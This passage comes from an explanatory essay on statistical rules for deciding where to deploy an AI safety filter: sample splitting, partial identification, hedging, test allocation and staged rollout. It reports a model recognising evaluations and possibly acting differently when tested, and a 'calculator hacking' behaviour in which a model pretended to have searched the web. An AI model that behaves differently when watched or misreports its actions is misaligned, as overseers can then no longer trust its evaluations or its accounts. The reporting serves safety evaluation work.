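Even with random sampling and perfect grading, the developer can mislead itself by defining segments after it sees the results. Suppose it splits its traffic into 20 groups, looking for one where the filter does harm. The filter's true effect is +0.5 in every group, and the estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 1. The lowest estimate will average about −1.4. If the developer exempts the worst-looking group whenever its estimate is negative, it will wrongly exempt a group more than 99% of the time.

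The CES rule is the most vulnerable here because it treats the lowest estimate as accurate. Its ceiling holds only for segments that the developer defined in advance. Pooling all traffic avoids the problem because no group can get an exemption.

The simplest fix is to split the data. In the econometric study *Evidence-Based Policy Learning*, Spiess and Syrgkanis (2021) use one part of an experiment to choose whom to treat and the rest to test that choice. The test remains valid as long as the held-out data are used for nothing else. In the example, the developer would find the worst-looking group in half the conversations and estimate the filter's effect on that group from the other half. The new estimate is right on average, but its standard error is 1.4, so it is still negative 36% of the time. If the developer requires statistically significant harm at the 5% level before exempting a group,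 wrong exemptions fall to about 2%, but the developer will also miss many groups where the filter is harmful. Testing the suspicious group on new data would let the developer use all the original data to find it, and may be affordable when new prompts are cheap to generate.

A required test can also change which segments are worth choosing. Spiess and Syrgkanis show that the best way to pass is to choose the group with the largest ratio of average effect to standard error. Suppose the true effects are +2.0 in A, +1.4 in B and +0.5 in C, and the held-out test is as precise as the original one. The ratio is about 4.5 for A and B together and 3.9 with C included. A team that mainly wants to pass would leave out C, even though the filter helps in C.

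Empirical Bayes can reduce the exaggeration without splitting the data, but only if the developer includes all 20 groups. The 20 estimates would differ by about as much as noise alone would produce, so the estimated τ would usually be small and the lowest estimate would move most of the way back to +0.5. If the developer includes only the worst group alongside its original four segments, the analysis omits the other 19 groups and doesn't account for the fact that −1.4 was selected as the lowest of 20 estimates.

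## When evaluation results do not carry over to deployment

The filter's effect in a test may differ from its effect in use, so a developer who avoids every error described so far could still make the wrong decision. A larger test gives a more accurate estimate of the effect under test conditions, but it doesn't reduce this difference.

Suppose the filter's effect in segment C is +0.3 under test conditions and −0.5 in deployment. With a standard error of 1.0, the CES rule wrongly applies the filter in 62% of tests, and this rises to 99.9% with a hundred times as much data.

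### Where the gap comes from

Even a perfectly random sample of prompts reflects only past traffic, and traffic changes with the seasons, the news and new product features. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For a typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

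The model also changes. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, 11 of the 20 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. GPT-5.1 had introduced a misbehaviour called "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Testing a filter on an earlier model could not have shown any effect on this misbehaviour.

Users also change their behavior in response to a filter. An offline test replays fixed prompts, so it doesn't measure how often users rephrase a refused request or take it to a segment without the filter. Suppose B's net effect of +1.4 is 2.4 points of harm avoided minus 1.0 point of usefulness lost. If a quarter of the users the filter stops in B present their health question as fiction and get their answer in C, the harm avoided falls to 1.8 points and the net effect to +0.8. If 58% do so, the net effect falls to about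 zero.

This movement also changes the decision about C. Over all traffic, the harm that moves from B to C is 0.3 × 2.4 × 0.25 = 0.18 points per 100 conversations. Filtering C would lose 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points if C's estimate is right. If the filter is as effective on these requests in C as in B, the developer should apply it in both segments once more than about 11% of the requests move. The regret formula leaves this out because it treats each segment's outcome as independent of the others. Movement is easiest between topics, since a user only has to reword the prompt, and hardest between segments that depend on vetting or proof of age.

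A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The model also took alignment tests, which look for deception and similar behaviour. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use.

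If the unfiltered model is more careful when it recognises a test, the filter has less harm to prevent, and the test underestimates the filter's benefit. However, a model may recognise a test without behaving differently.

### How well tests have predicted behaviour in use

Williams and colleagues also directly measured the gap between evaluation and deployment. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader estimated how often the new model misbehaved. After release, they applied the same grader to real traffic and compared the two rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

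The 60 forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes, although the method included an update made after the release. On average, the predicted and actual rates differed by a factor of 1.75. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2.

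OpenAI also runs more conventional tests, using difficult prompts taken from real traffic because they had caused trouble before. These tests were less accurate than the simulation. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation.

The simulation did less well against the assumption that misbehaviour rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 that didn't.

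Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one. If the two had matched, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old or unrepresentative prompts can also increase the error. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic.

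These results come from one company's models and exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files. The simulation covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show how people would try to get around a filter. The same grader produced both rates, so an error it made both before and after release would not show up as a gap between them. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear in only about one in ten simulations of a million conversations.

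The study measured how often models misbehave, not how much a mitigation helps, but it gives a rough idea of how large the gap between evaluation and deployment could be. If the test overstates the harm avoided in B by a factor of 1.75, the true figure is 1.4 points instead of 2.4, and the net effect is +0.4 instead of +1.4.

### When the data leave a range of effects

Economists call an effect partially identified if even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a range. Stoye analysed treatment choice this way in 2012 for experiments whose participants may differ from the people the planner will treat. In the simplest case, the developer assumes that the effect in use lies within a distance g of the effect in the test:

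Tested effect − g ≤ θ ≤ tested effect + g

The bound g limits how far a segment's test can differ from its own deployment, whereas κ limits how far segments differ from one another. The test contains no information about g.

Montiel Olea and colleagues show that if the tested effect can differ at all from the effect in use, every decision rule is admissible. This includes applying the filter only when the estimate is negative, which would be inadmissible if the two effects were always equal. When the tested effect is close to zero, the effect in use could be positive or negative. A rule that applies the filter more often than another does better in one case and worse in the other, so neither is always at least as good.

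Maximising worst-case welfare doesn't help, because it keeps the status quo regardless of the data. Minimax regret does use the data, but when the gap between evaluation and deployment is large compared with the noise, it often means applying the filter to only part of the traffic.

Even with unlimited test data, filtering only part of the traffic can minimize the worst-case loss. Suppose the tested effect is exactly +0.4 and the effect in use can differ from it by up to g = 1, so it lies between −0.6 and +1.4. Filtering all traffic could lose 0.6 points, and filtering none could lose 1.4. Filtering 70% of the traffic loses at most 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 points if the filter is harmful, and at most 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 if it is useful. Any other fraction has a larger worst-case loss.

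### The threshold for hedging

With a noisy test, hedging of this kind is needed only if

g > √(π/2) × σ ≈ 1.25σ

Montiel Olea and colleagues report that below this threshold, the CES rule is the only rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Above it, infinitely many rules share the smallest worst-case regret of g/2, but none of them is a simple cut-off on the estimate. Those that respond sensibly to the estimate, never becoming less favourable to the filter as it rises, all randomise for some results.

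Noise in the test makes the developer's decision harder to predict. In the imagined game, where an opponent picks the true effects, a precise test lets the opponent choose an effect just below zero in the test and a positive effect in deployment, knowing that the CES rule will almost always withhold the filter. With a noisy test, the estimates vary enough to prevent this. One of the optimal rules in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* is equivalent to adding artificial noise to the estimate until its standard error reaches the threshold, then applying the filter if the result is positive.

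If the gap can be as large as one point, the threshold applies to segments with a standard error below 0.80, which means A and B. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the optimal rule that randomises for the narrowest range of estimates. It filters a fraction

(estimate + h) / (2h)

of the traffic, or none of it if the estimate is below −h and all of it if the estimate is above h. The number h is the positive solution of h = g × (1 − 2Φ(−h/σ)).

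With g = 1, h is 0.94 in A and 0.84 in B. Both estimates are well above these values, so the developer filters all the traffic in A and B. It doesn't filter C and D because their tests are noisy enough for the CES rule. It would make the same decisions without a gap. The artificial-noise rule would filter almost as much, 99.9% of the traffic in A and 99.6% in B. The difference would have been larger if A's estimate had been +0.94, because the artificial-noise rule would then have filtered 93% of A's traffic instead of all of it.

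The next table shows how large g must be for the narrowest rule to hedge at all, and how large it must be for the rule to hedge on the developer's actual estimates.

| Segment | Estimate | σ | Hedges for some estimates if g exceeds | Hedges for this estimate if g exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, coding | +2.0 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| B, health | +1.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.43 |
| C, fiction | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
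| D, a language with little data | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.51 | 2.61 |

The last column is probably the most useful for a developer that can't settle on a value for g. If g is 1.5, for example, the rule filters all the traffic in A, 97% in B, 31% in C and none in D. The rule doesn't hedge in D, even though D's test is the least informative, because the noise in D's estimate already makes the decision unpredictable.

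The gap weakens the guarantee much more than it worsens the decisions. With g = 1 in every segment, the CES rule's largest regret over all traffic rises from 0.133 to 0.527 points per 100 conversations, and the best possible rule reduces this only to 0.513.

Hedging becomes more valuable as tests become more precise. If the developer ran a test 25 times as large in A, the CES rule's largest regret there would rise from 0.53 to 0.79, because the opponent could predict the decision more easily. It would approach 1.0 as the test grew without limit. The hedged rule's largest regret would be 0.5 at all of these test sizes.

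### When the likely direction is known

So far we have assumed that the effect in use could be either larger or smaller than the tested effect, but a developer that knows more about the direction of the gap should adjust the estimate first. If the model is more careful in tests than in use, the effect in use might lie between 0.5 points below the tested effect and 1.5 points above it. Adding 0.5 to the estimate makes this range symmetrical again, with g = 1. C's adjusted estimate is then +0.1, so the developer applies the filter there, although a symmetrical gap of one point around the original estimate did not change that decision.

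A filter may also lose part of its effect in use, for instance because people learn to rephrase. Stoye allows for this by assuming that the effect in use is within g of a fraction a of the tested effect. The developer should then hedge when g/a > 1.25σ. If the filter keeps half its tested effect, give or take one point, this means hedging in any segment with a standard error below 1.6, which now includes C. The developer would filter 37% or 39% of C's traffic, depending on which optimal rule it chooses.

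### Filtering a fraction of the traffic

A developer could apply a randomised rule by tossing a weighted coin once for the whole segment or by filtering a random share of its conversations. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* points out that the two have the same expected regret. Their risks differ, however. In the earlier case, where the probability of filtering is 70%, if the filter is very useful, a single coin toss has a 30% chance of losing 1.4 points, while filtering 70% of conversations loses 0.42 points for certain.

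In economics, Manski (2008) argues more broadly in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* that a planner choosing between the status quo and an innovation should, where feasible, decide how many people get each. When it is unclear which is better, the minimax-regret allocation always gives the innovation to some people and the status quo to the rest, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently.

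Partial deployment also gives the developer information that an offline test can't provide. By filtering a random 70% of conversations in a segment and comparing them with the rest, the developer can estimate the filter's effect with real users and the current model. If about 5% of conversations go badly, roughly 9,000 conversations would give a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, the same as in A's test. Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that institutions that favour the status quo may never learn whether an innovation is better.

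The fraction can change over time. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* proposes recalculating it for each new group of patients as evidence accumulates, so that a new drug could go on limited sale while long-term trials continue. A developer could likewise recalculate the fraction for each new week of traffic.

The argument for filtering only a fraction of traffic holds only if filtering 70% of it produces 70% of the filter's effect. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that this requires one person's treatment not to affect another's outcome. A similar assumption fails for a filter on deliberate misuse, because a person blocked in one conversation can try again in another. If the developer assigns the filter separately to each conversation, someone who tries in five conversations has an 83% chance of reaching the unfiltered model at least once. Most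 of the benefit could disappear while ordinary users still get 70% of the needless refusals.

Applying the mitigation to a random fraction of cases is therefore better suited to harms that nobody is seeking, such as careless medical advice. Even then, a safety team may refuse, because it would have to explain to someone harmed by an unfiltered answer that the protection existed but was withheld at random. Montiel Olea and colleagues mention fairness and inconvenience as reasons to randomise as rarely as possible. Running two versions of the system also makes complaints harder to investigate.

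A team that insists on a single policy for each segment can compare the worst losses from the two options. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2022) develops this approach for choices between separate options, minimising the largest regret over the effects that remain possible given what the data can reveal. With the simple gap used here, applying the filter could lose g minus the tested effect, and withholding it could lose g plus the tested effect. Applying it therefore has the smaller worst loss whenever the tested effect is positive, which is the CES rule again. In the example, insisting on a single policy raises the largest regret by less than 3%, but with unlimited test data it would double that regret.

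### A gap that every segment shares

Many causes of the gap between evaluation and deployment results affect all segments. For example, if the model recognises the test format, it may do so in every language and on every topic. Pooling and shrinkage can't remove these causes, just as they can't remove a judge error shared by all segments.

Suppose the filter's effect and the gap are each the same across all four segments. The table compares each rule's largest regret over all traffic, in points per 100 conversations.

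| Largest shared gap | CES | Pooling, weighted by precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.113 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.251 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.572 |

These are the best possible conditions for pooling, yet a gap of half a point removes most of its advantage, and with a gap of one point it does worse than the CES rule. Pooling removes much of the random error, but it still estimates the wrong quantity. The pooled estimate's standard error is 0.35, so the developer should hedge if the gap could exceed 0.44 points. Hedging reduces pooling's largest regret at g = 1 to 0.5, the lowest that any rule can guarantee.

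If the filter is less effective in deployment than in the test by the same amount in every segment, shrinkage does not correct any of that gap. With τ = 1, neither C nor D should get the filter if the gap is more than 0.6 points. A would keep it unless the gap exceeded 1.8 points, and B would keep it unless the gap exceeded 1.3 points.

One advantage of a shared gap is that the developer can measure it in one segment and correct the estimates for the others. If the filter turned out to be 0.7 points less effective in A's real traffic than in A's test, the developer could subtract 0.7 points from the estimates for C and D. But it would first need a reason to think the gap is the same in those segments. People who write code may respond to a filter differently from people who write fiction, and a model that recognises coding tests may not recognise tests in D's language.

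## Where to spend further evaluation

In the example, the rules give different decisions only for segments C and D, and more test conversations there could resolve most of the differences. If outcomes vary equally in every segment, the original test had about 3,840 conversations per arm in A, 2,667 in B, 960 in C and 240 in D. Adding 1,000 per arm in each of C and D would reduce their standard errors to 0.70 and 0.88. If the estimates then stayed at −0.4 and −1.0, empirical Bayes with τ = 1 and minimax-regret shrinkage with κ = 0.5 would withhold the filter from both segments, as the CES rule does, while pooling would still apply it everywhere.

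### Sample sizes for a decision

A developer that wants good decisions should choose sample sizes that reduce regret, which are not always the ones that give the most precise overall average. Let n be the number of test conversations per arm in a segment, and S the standard deviation of its outcomes (strictly, the square root of the two arms' summed variances). The standard error is then S/√n, and the CES rule's worst-case regret is

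0.17 × sum over segments of p × S/√n

One more conversation in a segment lowers this sum by an amount proportional to pS/n^(3/2). If that amount is larger in D than in A, the developer can improve the test by moving a conversation from A to D. The best allocation makes it equal everywhere, so

n is proportional to (p × S)^(2/3)

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) derive this two-thirds rule in *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* for a researcher deciding whom to enrol in a trial with a fixed number of places. They prove that, apart from rounding, the rule minimizes worst-case regret when outcomes are normally distributed and each group gets its own decision.

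Neyman allocation instead makes n proportional to p × S, which minimises the variance of the overall mean. That variance is the sum of the squares of the terms p × S/√n. Squaring gives more weight to the largest terms, which usually belong to large segments. The regret formula adds the terms without squaring them, so it gives small segments more of the budget.

With equal outcome deviations, Neyman allocation is the same as allocation by traffic.

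| Segment | By traffic, or Neyman | Two-thirds rule | Original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, coding | 40% | 35% | 50% |
| B, health | 30% | 29% | 35% |
| C, fiction | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| D, a language with little data | 10% | 14% | 3% |
| CES rule's largest regret | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.133 |

The two-thirds rule is less than 1% better here than allocating by traffic. Most of the improvement over the original test comes from no longer neglecting segments C and D.

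A developer that has already run the original test can't reassign conversations from A and B, so it should add new ones where they lower the sum most. One more conversation in D lowers the sum 16 times as much as one more in A. With 2,000 extra conversations per arm, the first 365 or so should go to D and the rest to C and D together, for a total of about 1,000 each. This reduces the largest regret to 0.103, compared with 0.112 if the developer allocates the new conversations in proportion to traffic.

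Hu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a COVID-19 vaccine trial of about 9,320 people. They assume that 17% of the population is 65 or older and that outcomes vary almost twice as much in this group as in younger people. The table gives worst-case regret per 10,000 people, measured in severe COVID-19 cases. Each severe reaction to the injection counts as a small fraction of a case.

| Allocation | Under 65 | 65 and over | Whole population | Worse-off group |
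|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds rule | 6,100 | 3,218 | 4.60 | 9.36 |
| By population | 7,734 | 1,584 | 4.94 | 13.34 |
| Equal protection for both groups | 2,068 | 7,250 | 6.23 | 6.23 |

Using Neyman's formula would mean enrolling about 2,580 older people and would give a worst case of 4.64, nearly as good as the two-thirds rule. The researchers' own "Neyman" row is calculated without group size and has 6,074 older people. With the effects the real trial reported, the two-thirds rule had lower regret than allocation by population when the vaccine benefited both groups (0.67 against 0.75), but slightly higher regret when it benefited only the older group (1.16 against 1.07).

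The allocation for equal protection makes n proportional to S², which would give each of the filter's four segments a quarter of the budget. It suits a developer that promises the same guarantee to speakers of every language. If the developer instead bases one decision for all traffic on the plain average of all test conversations, Hu and colleagues show that it must sample in proportion to traffic, because any mismatch can make regret unlimited. Reweighting the results by traffic removes the mismatch, and Neyman allocation is then best.

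Shrinkage makes extra conversations in small segments less valuable, because the estimates for those segments also use data from the others. In a two-group simulation, Hu and colleagues found that the allocation with the lowest average regret was close to the two-thirds rule when the groups' effects were unrelated, and close to allocation by population when their correlation was 0.9. With only 100 participants, the best allocation over-sampled the larger group, because trying to learn about both groups risked learning too little about either.

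### Using the first results

The two-thirds rule doesn't use the estimates, so with a large enough budget it would send more conversations to A, where the decision is already clear. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) proposes a measure that does, called the A-value. In the paper, a planner can adopt a policy, reject it or pay for a second test. Under minimax regret, the planner should pay for the test only when the estimate is within a certain number of standard errors of zero, and that number falls as the test becomes more expensive. The A-value is the cost at which the planner should decide without the second test.

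The next table applies their formulas to the filter, assuming each segment gets a second test as precise as its first. The last column shows the traffic-weighted A-value divided by the size of that second test.

| Segment | Distance of estimate from zero, in standard errors | A-value, points per 100 conversations in the segment | Value over all traffic per 1,000 test conversations in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
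| A | 4.0 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| B | 2.3 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.073 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.048 |

The developer should therefore test D first, then C, and do no further testing on A and B. If the decision about D will cover a million conversations, repeating D's test is worth up to about 1,150 points, or 1,150 harmful answers avoided. The test needs only 240 conversations per arm, so it is probably worth running.

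Epanomeritakis and Viviano also prove that when there are many policies and a limited research budget, it is nearly optimal to fund research on the policies with the highest A-values per unit of cost. They applied the measure to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes and found that further research was valuable in only a few. For a $10 million programme, repeating an evaluation was worth about $3,500 at the median and about $310,000 on average. If each repeat cost $500,000, only three would be worth doing.

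A developer with a prior can calculate the expected benefit of more testing. With τ = 1, repeating D's test would save only 0.025 points per 100 later conversations, because the results in A and B already favour the filter and a second noisy test would seldom change the decision. With τ = 2, the options are nearly equal, and the test would save 0.31 points. The value of more data therefore depends on how much segments are assumed to differ, even though more data should make that assumption less important.

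The first results can also guide what the second test measures. In *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, Higbee (2026) uses a first wave of data to identify which unknowns matter most for the decision, then designs a second wave to study them. In an application to Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid families to keep children in school, Higbee estimates that this could cut regret by as much as 70% compared with the original design. If the developer is confident about how much harm the filter prevents in fiction but not about how often it blocks harmless stories, most of the new prompts should be harmless stories.

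### Better measurement or more conversations

Some of the budget may be better spent on more accurate measurement than on a larger sample. Opocher (2026), in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, studies a planner who assigns a treatment partly on the basis of a hidden trait, such as business skill, and can measure the trait more accurately or enrol more people in the experiment. More of the budget should go to measurement when the treatment's effect depends strongly on the trait and extra measurements greatly improve the estimate of that trait.

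In a trial of cash grants to 1,345 small-business owners in India, researchers measured skill using rankings by other owners. Choosing recipients by these rankings as well as ordinary characteristics raised estimated welfare by 3%. With a small budget, a larger trial with two rankers per person was better than the original study's five rankers, while with a large budget it was best to collect as many rankings as possible.

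A developer faces a similar choice when it has to infer who belongs to a segment, as OpenAI does with teenagers. It could improve its age prediction or test the protections on more conversations.

### When to stop

*Early Stopping in Contextual Bandits and Inferences* (2025) describes a stopping rule for experiments that adds the cost of the samples to an upper bound on the remaining regret. The experimenter can also require that bound to fall to a fixed limit before stopping, which could serve as a minimum guarantee for each segment.

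For one segment under the CES rule, worst-case regret is proportional to 1/√n and the cost of testing is proportional to n. Their sum is smallest when the worst-case regret is twice the testing cost. Suppose the decision about D will cover a million conversations, and a pair of test conversations, one per arm, costs the equivalent of half a point. The original 240 pairs cost 120 points and leave a worst-case regret of 3,400, so the developer should continue testing. It should stop at about 1,400 pairs, which cost 700 points and leave a worst-case regret of 1,400.

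This calculation leaves out what happens to users during the test. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also leave this out, reasoning that it matters little when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy. But the filter has to be either on or off for D's traffic during the test, and the wrong default can lose more than the test will save. Amounts in the next table are expected points per 100 conversations in D.

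| | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best decision without another test | On | Off |
| Saving after the test | 0.025 | 0.31 |
| Extra loss during the test if the filter is on | 0 | 0.13 |
| Extra loss during the test if the filter is off | 0.60 | 0 |

If τ is 1 and the filter stays off during the test, a policy that will last a year justifies waiting only about two weeks for the result. If the filter stays on instead, the only downside of waiting is having to run the test. If τ is 2 and the filter stays on, the test is worth running if it takes no more than eight months.

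A developer that can't choose between these values of τ should leave the filter on in D while it collects more data, because the most it expects to lose is 0.13 points, compared with 0.60 if it turns the filter off. Anthropic made a similar choice with its first biology safeguards for Fable 5. This default is harder to justify if the filter blocks a lot of valuable work, and it can easily become permanent if nobody sets a date for the decision.

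### Staged rollout

A developer that tests the filter on a random part of live traffic gives some real users the worse option. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, study a planner who tests a treatment on m of N people, half with it and half without, then gives everyone else the option that did better. If the true effect is θ,

Total regret = (m/2) × |θ| + (N − m) × |θ| × (probability of choosing the worse option)

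A larger test reduces the chance of a wrong choice but exposes more people to the worse option and leaves fewer to benefit from the result. Using a normal approximation, Kawato and Sakaguchi prove that testing more than a third of the population is never best, whatever the effect and the noise. In a simulation of 20,000 people based on the American job-training data, raising the tested share from one third to two thirds cut the chance of a wrong choice from 19% to 11%, but raised total regret from 28% to 36% of what the planner would lose by giving everyone the worse option.

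Testing on a third of conversations is usually far too much for AI traffic. Suppose D will have a million conversations and about 5% of them go badly. If the filter's effect is one percentage point, the best test uses about 16,000 conversations, or 1.6%. If the effect is 0.2 points, the best test uses about 14%. The developer doesn't know the effect in advance, and can't use minimax regret to choose the test size without a limit on how large the effect might be.

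The developer could roll the filter out in stages, starting with a randomised test in 1% of D's traffic, keeping the default elsewhere, and extending the test if the result is still unclear. A large effect will show up while few people are exposed to the worse option, and although a small effect takes longer to detect, it does less damage per conversation in the meantime. The developer should set the stages and the stopping rule beforehand, because stopping at the first favourable result would exaggerate the effect.

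Staged rollout works badly for rare harms. Suppose a filter halves the rate of some harmful answer, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. The test needs about 470,000 conversations per arm if one in 10,000 unfiltered conversations produces the harm, and about 47 million if one in a million does. In both cases, users in the unfiltered arm receive about 47 harmful answers before the test ends, and the filter would have stopped roughly half of them.

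That may be acceptable for mildly careless advice, but no developer should allow it for help with a biological weapon. For severe harms, the filter should stay on in live traffic while the developer measures its protection offline, using prompts written to provoke the harm. A staged rollout can still compare how many needless refusals a narrow filter and a broad one cause, because refusals are common enough to count quickly. The rollout won't show whether the narrow filter lets through the one request in a million that could cause severe harm, so the offline tests have to check this before the rollout begins.
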